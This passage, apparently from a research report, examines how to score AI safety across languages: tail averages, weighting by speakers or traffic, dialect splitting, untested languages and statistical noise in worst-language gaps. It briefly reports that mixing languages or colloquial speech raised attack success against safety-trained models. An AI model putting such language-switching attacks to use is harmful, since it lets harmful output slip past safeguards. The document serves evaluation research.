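Speech-recognition researchers already use tail averages over languages. *ML-SUPERB 2.0* (2024), a multilingual speech test, reported the mean error rate, the standard deviation across languages and the error rate in the worst language. For a competition based on it, *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) used the average error rate in each system's 15 worst languages. The entry described in *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) ranked first on the mean, with 27.4% of characters wrong, but fourth on the 15 worst languages, with 82.5%.

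Averaging several languages also makes the result less sensitive to chance in any one of them. This is an advantage over the gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) shows that chance alone can inflate the gap even when a system serves all languages equally well.

### Why risk specialists prefer tail averages to percentiles

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. Value at risk lacks one of them, subadditivity, which requires the risk of two holdings together to be no more than the sum of their separate risks.

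Acerbi and colleagues describe two bonds that never default together. Each repays 70 euros with 3% probability, 90 with 2% probability, and 100 otherwise. The 5% value at risk is 8.9 euros for each bond but 27.8 for the pair, so a bank that spreads its money over both seems to be taking far more risk. Expected shortfall is 20.9 euros for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, which is less than the 41.8 obtained by adding the two bonds' separate figures.

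A safety test can produce the same paradox. Suppose that half the prompts in each language concern self-harm and half concern weapons. A model answers 20% of the self-harm prompts harmfully in language 9 and 20% of the weapons prompts harmfully in language 10, and gives no other harmful answers. In each half of the test, the second-worst language has a rate of zero. Over the whole test, languages 9 and 10 both have a rate of 10%, so the second-worst rate is 10%, which is worse than in either half. The average of the worst two languages is 10% in each half and overall. When a test has two equal halves, the tail average for the whole test can never be worse than the mean of the tail averages for the halves.

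The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, accepted the case against value at risk and moved to expected shortfall in its January 2016 rules for banks' internal models. *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the change.

### From financial risk to fairness

*Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) applied these ideas to machine learning. It replaced a portfolio's loss in each possible future with a system's average loss in each group of people, such as its error rate for women. In a multilingual safety test, the groups are languages and the loss is the unsafe-response rate.

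Williamson and Menon list seven properties that a fairness risk measure should have. Two of them, monotonicity and law invariance, resemble the improvement and anonymity conditions from the first section. Another, aversity, requires the score to be worse than the mean whenever groups have unequal losses, which excludes the mean itself. CVaR has all seven properties, and they note that its two extremes match the principles of Rawls and Harsanyi.

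They exclude the mean plus the standard deviation, although they do not call it illegitimate. This score can get worse when results in one language improve. For example, Model B has a rate of 3.5% in every language, so its score is 3.5%. If the rate in one language falls to 0.5%, the mean falls to 3.2% but the standard deviation rises to 0.9 points, so the score rises to 4.1%. A tail average never gets worse when the rate in a language falls.

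Williamson and Menon wanted a measure that developers could use in training, where software adjusts a system step by step to lower its score on that measure. On census data with two groups, men and women, giving more weight to the worse-served group reduced both overall accuracy and the difference between the groups. A tester who compares finished models gets a ranking, but not a curve showing this trade-off.

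The meaning of α differs between papers, which matters to anyone borrowing a formula. For the worst three of ten languages, α is 0.3 in Acerbi and Tasche, who use it for the share of cases in the tail, and 0.7 in Williamson and Menon, who use it for the share left out. One of Williamson and Menon's equations mistakenly averages the $n\alpha$ largest losses, when the limits they state require the $n(1-\alpha)$ largest.

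### Minimum standards and poverty measures

A floor is a minimum standard that every language must meet. A floor of 95% on the safe-response rate is the same as a ceiling of 5% on the unsafe-response rate. Model B meets this floor in all ten languages, model A misses it in one, and model C misses it in three.

Counting failures like this is how governments have traditionally measured poverty, as the share of people below a poverty line. The count does not change if the poor become poorer. Thorbecke, Foster and Greer (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, proposed a family of measures that also takes account of how far below the line people are. According to their retrospective, *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (2010), the idea grew out of work on food poverty in Kenya. For a ceiling $z$ on unsafe-response rates, a version of their formula is

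$$P_a = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r_i > z} (r_i - z)^a .$$

The sum includes only the languages above the ceiling. If $a$ is 0, each counts as 1 and the result is the share of languages that fail. If $a$ is 1, the result is the average excess over all languages, with zero for those that pass. If $a$ is 2, large excesses count disproportionately. (The original formula divides each shortfall by the poverty line, which does not affect the ranking of models at a given line.)

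The last column below shows a variant of model C in which the rates in languages 8, 9 and 10 are 5%, 5% and 11% instead of 7% each.

| Measure, with a ceiling of 5% | Model A | Model B | Model C | Variant of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of languages that fail ($a=0$) | 10% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Average excess in points ($a=1$) | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average squared excess ($a=2$) | 25.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

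A has a smaller share of failing languages than C but a far worse average excess, because its language 10 is 16 points over the ceiling, while C's three failing languages are each only 2 points over. The variant shows how a developer could exploit the count. It has two fewer failing languages than C, but only because language 10 has become worse. Its average excess is the same as C's, and only the squared measure reflects the greater inequality.

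These measures avoid two problems from the previous section. The excess in points is the same whether testers use safe or unsafe rates (95 − 79 and 21 − 5 are both 16). The measures also have the subgroup consistency that Sen's score lacks.

### What an arbitrary threshold does

Nothing in the arithmetic says that the ceiling should be 5%. The table shows what happens at other levels.

| Ceiling | Failing languages: A, B, C | Average excess in points: A, B, C |
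|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1, 10, 3 | 2.0, 2.5, 1.8 |
| 3% | 1, 10, 3 | 1.8, 0.5, 1.2 |
| 4% | 1, 0, 3 | 1.7, 0, 0.9 |
| 7% | 1, 0, 0 | 1.4, 0, 0 |

Raising the ceiling from 3% to 4% takes B from failing in every language to failing in none, but changes its average excess by only half a point. Real models can be just as close to a threshold. In Anthropic's February card, three of the five Claude models would meet a 1% ceiling in every language, but only Opus 4.5 would meet a 0.8% ceiling.

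Economists deal with arbitrary poverty lines by trying many of them. According to the World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a comparison is robust if it holds at every line in the relevant range. The ranking of A and C by number of failing languages is not robust, because A has fewer at ceilings from 1% up to 7% and C has fewer from 7% up to 21%. By average excess, C is better than A at every ceiling below 21%, and at higher ceilings both have zero excess. Foster and colleagues explain that a lower average shortfall at every line also means higher welfare under every additive rule that gives more weight to gains by the worse-off. The ranking of B and C is not robust even by average excess, since C is better at ceilings below 2% and B is better at higher ones.

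A minimum standard also does not rank the models that pass it. With a ceiling of 5%, B scores the same as a model that never gives a harmful answer. A developer therefore needs a second rule for choosing among the models that pass, such as picking the one with the lowest mean. Under that rule, the developer releases B if the ceiling is 5%, since no other model passes. Raising the ceiling to 7% lets C pass too, and the developer releases C instead because its mean is lower. Since the ceiling can change which model is released, the developer has to justify its level by the harm that a given failure rate would do in use.

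## Which languages should count, and how much?

A minimum standard for every language, like most of the summaries described so far, counts a language with a million speakers the same as one with a billion. A tester can instead use a weighted mean, $\sum_i w_i r_i$, in which each language $i$ has its own weight $w_i$.

The per-language mean gives each of the $L$ languages a weight of $1/L$. The main alternatives weight languages by number of speakers, by the product's traffic or by exposure to harm.

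### Speakers, traffic and harm

Equal weights make sense when the tester wants to know how well safety training in English carries over to other languages, because each language is then another test of that transfer. They are harder to defend as fair between people, since each speaker of a small language counts for more than each speaker of a large one.

Weighting by speakers removes that imbalance, but speaker counts are rough. *Location Not Found* (2026), a study of regional bias in language models, had no single authoritative source for them. For India, it applied percentages from the 2011 census to the 2024 population. It also counted everyone with a working knowledge of a language, so a Nigerian who knows Yoruba, Pidgin and English would count three times. Counting only first languages avoids this, but then someone whose first language is Yoruba counts only as a Yoruba speaker, even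 if they type only in English.

A developer that already has users can weight languages by traffic, meaning each language's share of the messages that the product receives. Suppose that language 10 in the three-model example carries 1% of the traffic and the other nine languages carry 11% each. Model A's weighted rate is then

$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 21\% = 1.2\%,$$

compared with 3.5% for B and 2.4% for C. A now looks best, although C beat it under every rule that met the three conditions in the first section. Traffic weights break one of those conditions, anonymity, because it now matters which language has the 21% rate. A beats C whenever language 10 has less than 30% of the combined weight of languages 8, 9 and 10.

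Traffic measures current use, which may depend on how well the product works in each language. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. In Asia and Africa, people used English more than estimates of local English skills would suggest. Languages in which models did badly on a knowledge test mostly had less than a hundredth of the use that English had, and African languages were almost absent. The study cannot show that poor performance caused the low use, and models have improved since. If it did, weighting by traffic is partly circular, because poor performance in a language reduces the weight given to that language. Language 10 might carry 1% of the traffic only because nine tenths of its speakers switched to English when the model worked badly in their own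 language, and its failures would then count for little.

To predict the number of harmful answers, a developer needs each language's share of *harmful* requests, not its share of all traffic, which includes requests for recipes and homework help. If language 10 has 1% of all messages but 5% of the harmful ones, A's rate is 2.0% instead of 1.2%. Measuring these shares requires a filter that recognises harmful requests in every language. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review by Mustafa and Wu (2026), reports that the filter WildGuard had an F1 score of 79% on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2% on Tamil. (F1 combines the share of harmful messages that a filter flags with the share of flagged messages that are harmful.) A developer relying on WildGuard could badly misjudge how much harm Tamil speakers face. Even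 with an accurate filter, past requests are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can change language.

When the weights are unequal, one language can dominate the result. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests models for bias, checks for this with the effective number, $1/\sum w_i^2$. It weighted 24 models by usage, and because one of them had 40% of the weight, the effective number of models was 5.3. The same check works for languages. If English has 60% of the traffic and nine other languages share the rest equally, the effective number of languages is 2.6, and the weighted rate mostly reflects the rate in English.

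### Between equal languages and equal speakers

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a formula that moves gradually from equal languages to equal speakers. If language $i$ has $n_i$ speakers, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{n_i^{\tau}}{n_1^{\tau} + n_2^{\tau} + \dots + n_L^{\tau}}.$$

When τ (tau) is 0, every language has the same weight. When τ is 1, each language's weight is proportional to its number of speakers. Values in between give larger languages more weight, but less than their share of speakers.

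Suppose that language 10 has 10 million speakers and each of the other nine has 110 million.

| τ | Weight of language 10 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

A overtakes C when τ is only about 0.06, so even a slight move towards counting speakers changes the winner.

Blasi and colleagues used these weights to average "utility", which is a system's performance divided by the best possible performance. For translation out of English, the average was 0.25 when each speaker counted equally and about 0.005 when each language did. Published results covered only 101 of the world's more than 6,500 languages, but those included most of the largest ones.

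The choice of τ also changed which languages took priority. Weighting languages by number of speakers favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already served fairly well. Intermediate values of τ favoured large but neglected languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and values near zero favoured very small ones, such as North Sami and the Australian language Warlpiri.

Those results predate ChatGPT. In 2023, Song and colleagues applied the same metric to 966 datasets in 190 languages, and the task with the widest coverage reached the languages of 59% of the world's speakers. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) tests models in up to 200 languages and gives each tested language equal weight. This corresponds to τ = 0, but only among the languages tested, so its averages are not comparable with the 0.005.

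*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. It found none for 2,171 of the languages. Among the rest, the number of models was roughly proportional to the number of speakers raised to the power 0.31, so a language with ten times as many speakers had about twice as many models. Developers have collectively behaved as if τ were about 0.3, but there are large exceptions. For example, Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. These counts indicate where developers have put effort, but don't measure how good or safe the models are.

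### Why weights are not inequality aversion

Weights settle who counts. Inequality aversion (ε, or the exponent $p$ when the score uses unsafe-response rates) settles how much being badly served counts. A score can include both:

$$\left(w_1 r_1^{\,p} + w_2 r_2^{\,p} + \dots + w_L r_L^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The table uses the earlier traffic shares, 1% for language 10 and 11% for each of the others.

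| Weights | $p$ | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% | C |
| Equal | 2 | 6.7% | 3.5% | 3.9% | B |
| Traffic | 1 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% | A |
| Traffic | 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% | A |
| Traffic | 3 | 4.5% | 3.5% | 4.3% | B |

With traffic weights, $p = 2$ is no longer enough to make B the winner. Someone who cares about the speakers of language 10 could raise $p$ or give the language more weight. If the developer then cuts the rate in language 10 from 21% to 1%, the extra priority from $p$ disappears, but any extra weight remains. Equal weights therefore favour small languages even when the model serves them very well, so they are a poorly targeted way to help speakers of badly served languages.

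### Percentiles over speakers

A percentile can also be calculated over speakers, by ranking them from worst served to best served and taking the unsafe-response rate for the person 5% of the way along. If 1% of speakers use language 10 and 11% use each of the others, this person's rate is 1% for model A, 3.5% for B and 7% for C. A ranks best because the only speakers it serves badly are the 1% who use language 10, and they all fall before the 5% mark. If 6% of speakers used language 10, A's figure would rise to 21%.

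The tail average changes less abruptly because it weights language 10 by its share of speakers. For the worst-served 5% of speakers, A's average is $(1 \times 21\% + 4 \times 1\%)/5$, or 5.0%, while B's is 3.5% and C's is 7.0%.

### Splitting and adding languages

The line between a language and a dialect is often political, and testers draw it differently. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) counts Brazilian and European Portuguese as one language because many papers do not specify which they tested. When a dataset has one language in two scripts, Pomerenke and colleagues keep only the more common script.

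These decisions can change which model ranks first. Suppose a tester splits language 10 into four dialects, and each model's rate in every dialect is the same as its rate in the whole language. The list now has 13 entries. Model A's per-language mean rises from 3.0% to 7.2% and C's from 2.8% to 3.8%, while B's stays at 3.5%. B now ranks first, although no speaker's experience has changed. Splitting language 1 instead would lower A's mean to 2.5% and C's to 2.4%.

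| Summary | Does it survive a split into identical parts? |
|---|---|
| Worst-language rate, gap, or a floor that every language must meet | Yes |
| Mean, power mean, percentile or tail average weighted by speakers or traffic | Yes |
| Pooled mean | Only if the parts share the original prompts |
| Per-language mean, or Atkinson, Gini and Sen scores with equal weights | No |
| Percentile, tail average or share of failing languages, counted over languages | No |
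| Leximin | No |

Splitting a language into dialects with the same rate can change a leximin ranking but not a maximin one, because leximin breaks ties by how many languages share the worst rate. The split can also change a score under the τ formula unless τ = 1. Before the weights are rescaled to add up to one, splitting a language into $k$ equal dialects multiplies its total weight by $k^{1-\tau}$. With four dialects, the weight is multiplied by four at τ = 0 and by two at τ = 0.5.

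Dialects are rarely identical. In a question-answering test that Blasi and colleagues analysed, results were about 10% lower for Coastal Swahili speakers in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya. A language's overall failure rate is an average of its dialects' rates, so at least one dialect must have a rate as high or higher. Splitting a language into dialects can therefore raise the worst-language rate but never lower it, and a model may look worse only because it was tested on a finer list.

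Adding related languages has a similar effect to splitting one. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), a linguistics paper, gives an example of three closely related languages with 18, 20 and 22 consonants and a fourth language with 40. The simple mean is 25. Giving the relatives a weight of 0.2 each and the fourth language 0.4 raises it to 28. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) develops a general method for weighting collections of tests, in which near-copies share weight and adding one hardly changes the weights of tests that are unlike it. The user has to supply a measure of distance, which for languages could reflect ancestry, script or how similarly models fail.

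Splitting weight among related languages is sensible if the tester is using the languages as a sample to estimate how well safety training carries over in general. But it is wrong if each language represents the people who speak it, because Danish speakers do not matter less when a test also includes Norwegian.

### People who use more than one language

Many people mix languages, often within a sentence. This is ordinary communication in much of Africa (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*). But Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of 27 safety benchmarks (standard tests) made no allowance for dialects or mixing. In one that did, mixing languages raised the success rate of attacks by 46.7% compared with English alone. They also describe tests in which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian.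 *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) cites similar failures when users typed Arabic in Latin letters, as many do online.

A good score in formal Arabic or Indonesian does not necessarily mean that a model is safe for the people who speak those languages. If a model's unsafe-response rate is 1% on standard text and 9% on text that mixes languages, and half of a group's harmful requests are mixed, the group's actual rate is 5%. For safety, it is better to score each way of writing separately, such as Hindi in its own script, Hindi in Latin letters, or a mixture of Hindi and English. Weighting each by its share of use also avoids counting a bilingual person twice.

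Speaking a second language protects people from some failures more than others. Someone who speaks Yoruba and English can ask again in English after a needless refusal in Yoruba, but may have no reason to do so after getting dangerous advice about self-harm.

### Languages that nobody tested

The largest omission is the languages with no results, which have zero weight in any published average. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that safety researchers studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. Krasnodębska and colleagues found 111 languages across the datasets in 43 papers. Of those datasets, 89.7% included a language from the best-resourced of six classes, and 7.7% included one from the lowest class, the "Left-Behinds".

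In Mustafa and Wu's review, only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 benchmarks of general ability. Researchers can evidently collect such data, but they have seldom done so for safety. Lemofouet and colleagues add that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other regions. The established tests that *BabelSafe* (2026) describes each cover between 9 and 28 languages, and *AIR-BENCH Live* covers four.

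How much this matters depends on how languages are weighted. The 111 languages make up less than 2% of the world's languages, but a list of that size can cover most people. For example, Pomerenke and colleagues tested 100 to 200 languages, which cover 80% to 95% of the world's speakers.

Researchers usually leave out missing results without comment, which can distort even a simple comparison. Yong and colleagues reprint harmlessness scores (higher is better) for four models from 2022 and 2023 in ten languages. Llama-2 averages 77.5 and Vicuna 69.3, but Llama-2 has no results for Arabic and Bengali, where Vicuna scored only 43.4 and 18.4. On the eight languages where both have results, Vicuna is slightly ahead, by 78.9 to 77.5. Filling the blanks with zeros doesn't solve this unless the tester checks which way the scale runs, because zero is the worst possible harmlessness score but the best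 possible unsafe-response rate. Khanuja and colleagues published their Gini coefficients for Indian languages both with and without the untested languages.

A tester could instead predict the missing rates from related languages or from the amount of available text. Blasi and colleagues did this for translation. If no one had tested Greek to Chinese, they multiplied the scores for Greek to English and English to Chinese. Safety has no such chain of steps to multiply, and the obvious predictors can fail. Mustafa and Wu describe a competition to detect hate speech in four languages. The best system for Bodo scored 0.85, against 0.81 for English, even though Bodo had the least available text. The organisers attributed this partly to the Bodo dataset, whose labellers agreed with each other more often. Predictions may help testers decide which language to test next, but they are weak evidence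 that a model is safe in a particular language.

The remaining option is to state an assumption about the untested languages and include it in the score. Suppose the ten equally weighted languages in the three-model example cover 80% of a product's speakers.

| Assumed rate for the other 20% of speakers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average in tested languages | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
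| The model's rate in its worst tested language | 6.6% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 22.2% |

A reader who applies a published average to everyone implicitly assumes the first row. The second row favours B, because uneven results in tested languages suggest that some untested languages may have unexpectedly bad results. An untested language could still be worse than any tested one, so only the third row is a true upper limit. It adds the same 20 points to every model, so it does not help to choose between them, but it shows how little can be concluded from the test about the whole population.

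If a score uses only the worst tested language, testing another can lower the score but never raise it, so a developer who wants a good score has a reason to test few. Counting every untested language as a complete failure removes that reason, because testing another can then never lower the score. This assumption is too pessimistic as a forecast, and it is unnecessary where the product does not operate in untested languages. Yong and colleagues ask for a more modest step, a disclaimer naming the languages in which a model has had no safety training, so that speakers know of the risk.

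## How much of a worst-language result is chance?

Even a sound test can, by chance, make a model look less safe in one language than it is. Each language's measured failure rate depends partly on which prompts the testers used, so some rates come out too low and others too high. The worst measured rate tends to be one of those that came out too high.

### Why the worst of many results looks too bad

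Suppose that $L$ languages all have the same true unsafe-response rate $r$, and that each gets $n$ independent prompts. In any one language, the measured rate typically misses the true one by the standard error, $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. The worst of the measured rates is on average about

$$r + c_L\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}},$$

where $c_L$ is 0.56 for two languages, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. If the true rate is 10% and each language has 100 prompts, the standard error is 3 points, so the worst of ten languages will measure nearly 15% on average. The best will look better than it is by a similar amount, which makes the gap between them doubly misleading.

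Sabadin and colleagues used a simulation to find the average measured gap between the best and worst languages when there is no true gap.

| Languages compared | 50 prompts each | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 points | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

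Halving the false gap takes four times as many prompts per language, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$. If one developer tested five languages with 400 prompts each and another tested twenty with 50 each, their gaps are therefore not comparable.

The bias is largest for models that perform equally well in all languages. Model B's true rate is 3.5% in every language, but with 200 prompts per language its worst measured rate would average 5.6%. In about 63% of such tests, at least one language would measure above 5%, so B would seem to exceed a 5% ceiling even though its true rate is below it in every language. Model A's worst measured rate has almost no bias, because language 10 is so much worse than the others that it comes last in practically every test.

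### Is the gap larger than chance?

The bootstrap is a common way to show the uncertainty in a statistic. The tester repeatedly resamples the test results with replacement, recalculates the statistic each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the values. Sabadin and colleagues found that this method fails for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. With ten languages, the interval never included a true gap of zero, because the calculated gap cannot be negative. It included a true gap of 10 points in only 64% to 76% of runs, instead of the intended 95%.

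They recommend a permutation test instead:

1. Calculate the observed gap.
2. Put the results from all languages into one pile, shuffle them, and deal them back out so that each language has as many as before.
3. Calculate the gap in the shuffled data, where any difference between languages is due to chance.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The average shuffled gap is the one to expect under equal service.
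5. Report how far the observed gap exceeds that average, and the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed one. This share is the p-value.

If many prompts come from one template, the tester should shuffle whole templates, because their results tend to rise and fall together.

In the small test of Llama-3.1-8B described earlier, English had no unsafe answers, and the worst of the other five languages was 10.7 points behind it. If the model were equally safe in all six languages and still gave 35 unsafe answers in total, chance would produce an average gap of about 8 points, and a gap of at least 10.7 points about one time in five, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the languages differ in safety.

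If the testers had planned from the start to compare English with the rest, they could have used a narrower test of how often all 35 unsafe answers would fall outside English by chance. This happens in about one in 800 shuffles. The test of the gap is much less sensitive because it allows for every language that might have come first or last.

Test sets must be fairly large to detect a real shortfall. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, if most languages have an error rate of 10%, about 200 prompts per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse. Detecting a 5-point shortfall takes about 800 per language. These numbers hardly change between five and twenty languages, but they apply to each comparison separately, so a tester who wants to compare languages on both self-harm and weapons needs that many prompts per language for each subject.

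### Five moderation systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues applied the method to moderation systems, which label messages as harmful or harmless rather than answering them. They used two public collections of hate-speech tests that native speakers wrote or checked. One part has about 140 hateful messages per language, without slurs or swear words. The other has harmless messages that look like hate, such as one that quotes an insult to condemn it.

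The table shows how well each system told hateful messages from harmless ones. For every system except the keyword list, the score is the chance that it rates a random hateful message as more harmful than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The keyword list and the native speakers gave only yes-or-no answers, so each of their scores is the average of the share of hateful messages labelled correctly and the share of harmless messages labelled correctly. The last two columns give the gap between languages in the share of hateful messages missed, and the gap expected by chance.

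| System | Average of nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters | Gap in hate missed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 45.7 points | 19.7 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 57.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 39.3 | 12.7 |
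| Native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 | | |

The larger Qwen3Guard model has about 13 times as many parameters as the smaller one. It was much better in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. It missed 9% to 24% of the hateful messages in the nine languages, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi. PolyGuard was also weak in Arabic and Hindi, although its training covered both. The messages were readable, since native speakers classified most of them correctly. In this test, the more capable model had a better average but a wider spread between languages.

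All five gaps in missed hate are larger than chance would explain, though the evidence is weaker for the toxicity classifier (p = 0.03). Chance alone would produce large gaps because each language's hateful messages came from only about 20 templates. For false alarms on harmless messages, the larger Qwen3Guard had a gap of 11.2 points, but chance would produce 11.6. A reader who saw only the 11.2-point gap might conclude that the model treated some language unfairly.

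The three guard models were working outside their usual task of judging requests to a chatbot, and none of the eleven languages is truly low-resource. All three researchers are affiliated with Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. They argue that moderation should judge what a message does rather than which words it contains. Tuteliq works on this approach, so they have an interest in finding that existing systems fall short. But they tested no Tuteliq product, and the data and models are public.

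### Removing noise from the spread

The variance between languages uses every result, not only the two extremes, and its bias is easy to calculate. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the variance of the measured rates is on average

$$\text{true variance between groups} + \text{average squared standard error}.$$

The correction subtracts an estimate of the second term, the average squared standard error. A negative result is reported as zero. With 200 prompts per language, model B's measured rates would have a variance of about 1.7, in squared percentage points. The average squared standard error is also 1.7, so the corrected variance is about zero. For model A, the noise adds 1.3 to a true variance of 40, so the correction makes little difference.

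The correction alone does not fix the bootstrap. Each bootstrap sample is a random draw from data that already contain random error, so it has nearly twice the noise of the original data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each bootstrap sample, which they call double correction. They simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal-sized groups and counted how often the intervals contained the true variance.

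| Method | Groups truly equal | Groups truly unequal |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 15.4% |
| Single correction | 0% | 67.6% |
| Double correction | 99.7% | 94.9% |

The choice of method also changed the conclusion on real data. One test used a model trained on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often it correctly identified high earners of different ages and races. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity between groups, but after the double correction the data were compatible with no disparity.

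The same subtraction works for the power mean with $p = 2$. On average, sampling noise raises each squared rate by the square of that rate's standard error, so a tester can subtract the average squared standard error from the average squared rate before taking the square root. The minimum and the gap have no equally simple correction.

### Partial pooling

A tester with few prompts in some languages can also use the results from other languages to steady the estimates. This method, called partial pooling or shrinkage, moves each language's measured rate $z_i$ towards the group average $m$:

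$$\text{estimate}_i = \gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,m, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the true variance between languages and $d_i$ is the squared standard error in language $i$. A result based on many prompts barely changes, while one based on few prompts moves most of the way to the average. Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that a model of this kind can make separate corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary, because it pulls the extreme results that cause false alarms toward the average.

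The gain depends on what else the tester knows. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of the language model phi-4 on 34 types of task from a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type, and checked the estimates against the results for every question. Without pooling, the typical error was 8.2 points, and shrinking the results towards a common average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and which benchmark each task belonged to. For languages, testers might similarly use earlier models' results on the same prompts and group the languages by family or script.

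Partial pooling can conceal a true outlier. Suppose the average unsafe-response rate is 3% and languages usually differ from it by about 2 points, so $\sigma^2$ is 4. A new language has only 25 prompts, and 5 of them (20%) draw unsafe answers. The standard error is 8 points, so $d_i$ is 64 and $\gamma_i$ is 4/68, or about 0.06. The pooled estimate is 4.0%, which is 16 points too low if the true rate is 20%. With 1,000 prompts and the same measured rate, the pooled estimate would be about 15%.

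According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), pooling, or replacing a group's result with the average, reduces the expected squared error only if the group's true distance from the average is less than the result's standard error. In the example, the distance is 17 points and the standard error is 8, so pooling increases the expected error. Pooling is especially risky for low-resource languages, because they often have the fewest prompts and may also be furthest from the average.

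Cancer maps have the same problem. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) simulated cancer rates in US counties with an average population of 80,000. The counties with the highest raw rates averaged only 16,000 people, because rates in small counties vary most by chance. After partial pooling, the counties with the highest estimates averaged 190,000 people, because pooling had moved the small counties' estimates towards the national average. Likewise, a language with little test data can look alarming in raw results and ordinary in pooled ones, whatever its true rate.

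Intervals can miss the true value too often for the same reason. In simulated drug trials, *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) found that one shrinkage method lowered the average error. But its 95% intervals did worst for a subgroup that really differed from the others, containing the true effect only 78% of the time. Pooling therefore suits a tester who wants accurate estimates for most languages. Someone looking for the worst language should see the raw rate and the number of prompts beside every pooled estimate.

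### What can a perfect score prove?

A strong model may give no unsafe answers in some languages. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes performance on the fixed questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar ones. Zero failures in 200 prompts shows how the model did on those prompts in that run, but is weaker evidence of how it will handle users' requests.

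The usual error bar is uninformative when the measured rate $\hat r$ is zero, because it is a multiple of $\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)/n}$ and so has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, criticise this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which give sensible results when $\hat r$ is zero.

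If 200 independent prompts produce no failures, a tester can calculate an exact upper bound on the true failure rate $r$. The chance of no failures is $(1-r)^{200}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 1.5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5%. A bound of 0.5% would take about 600 prompts without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% about 3,000.

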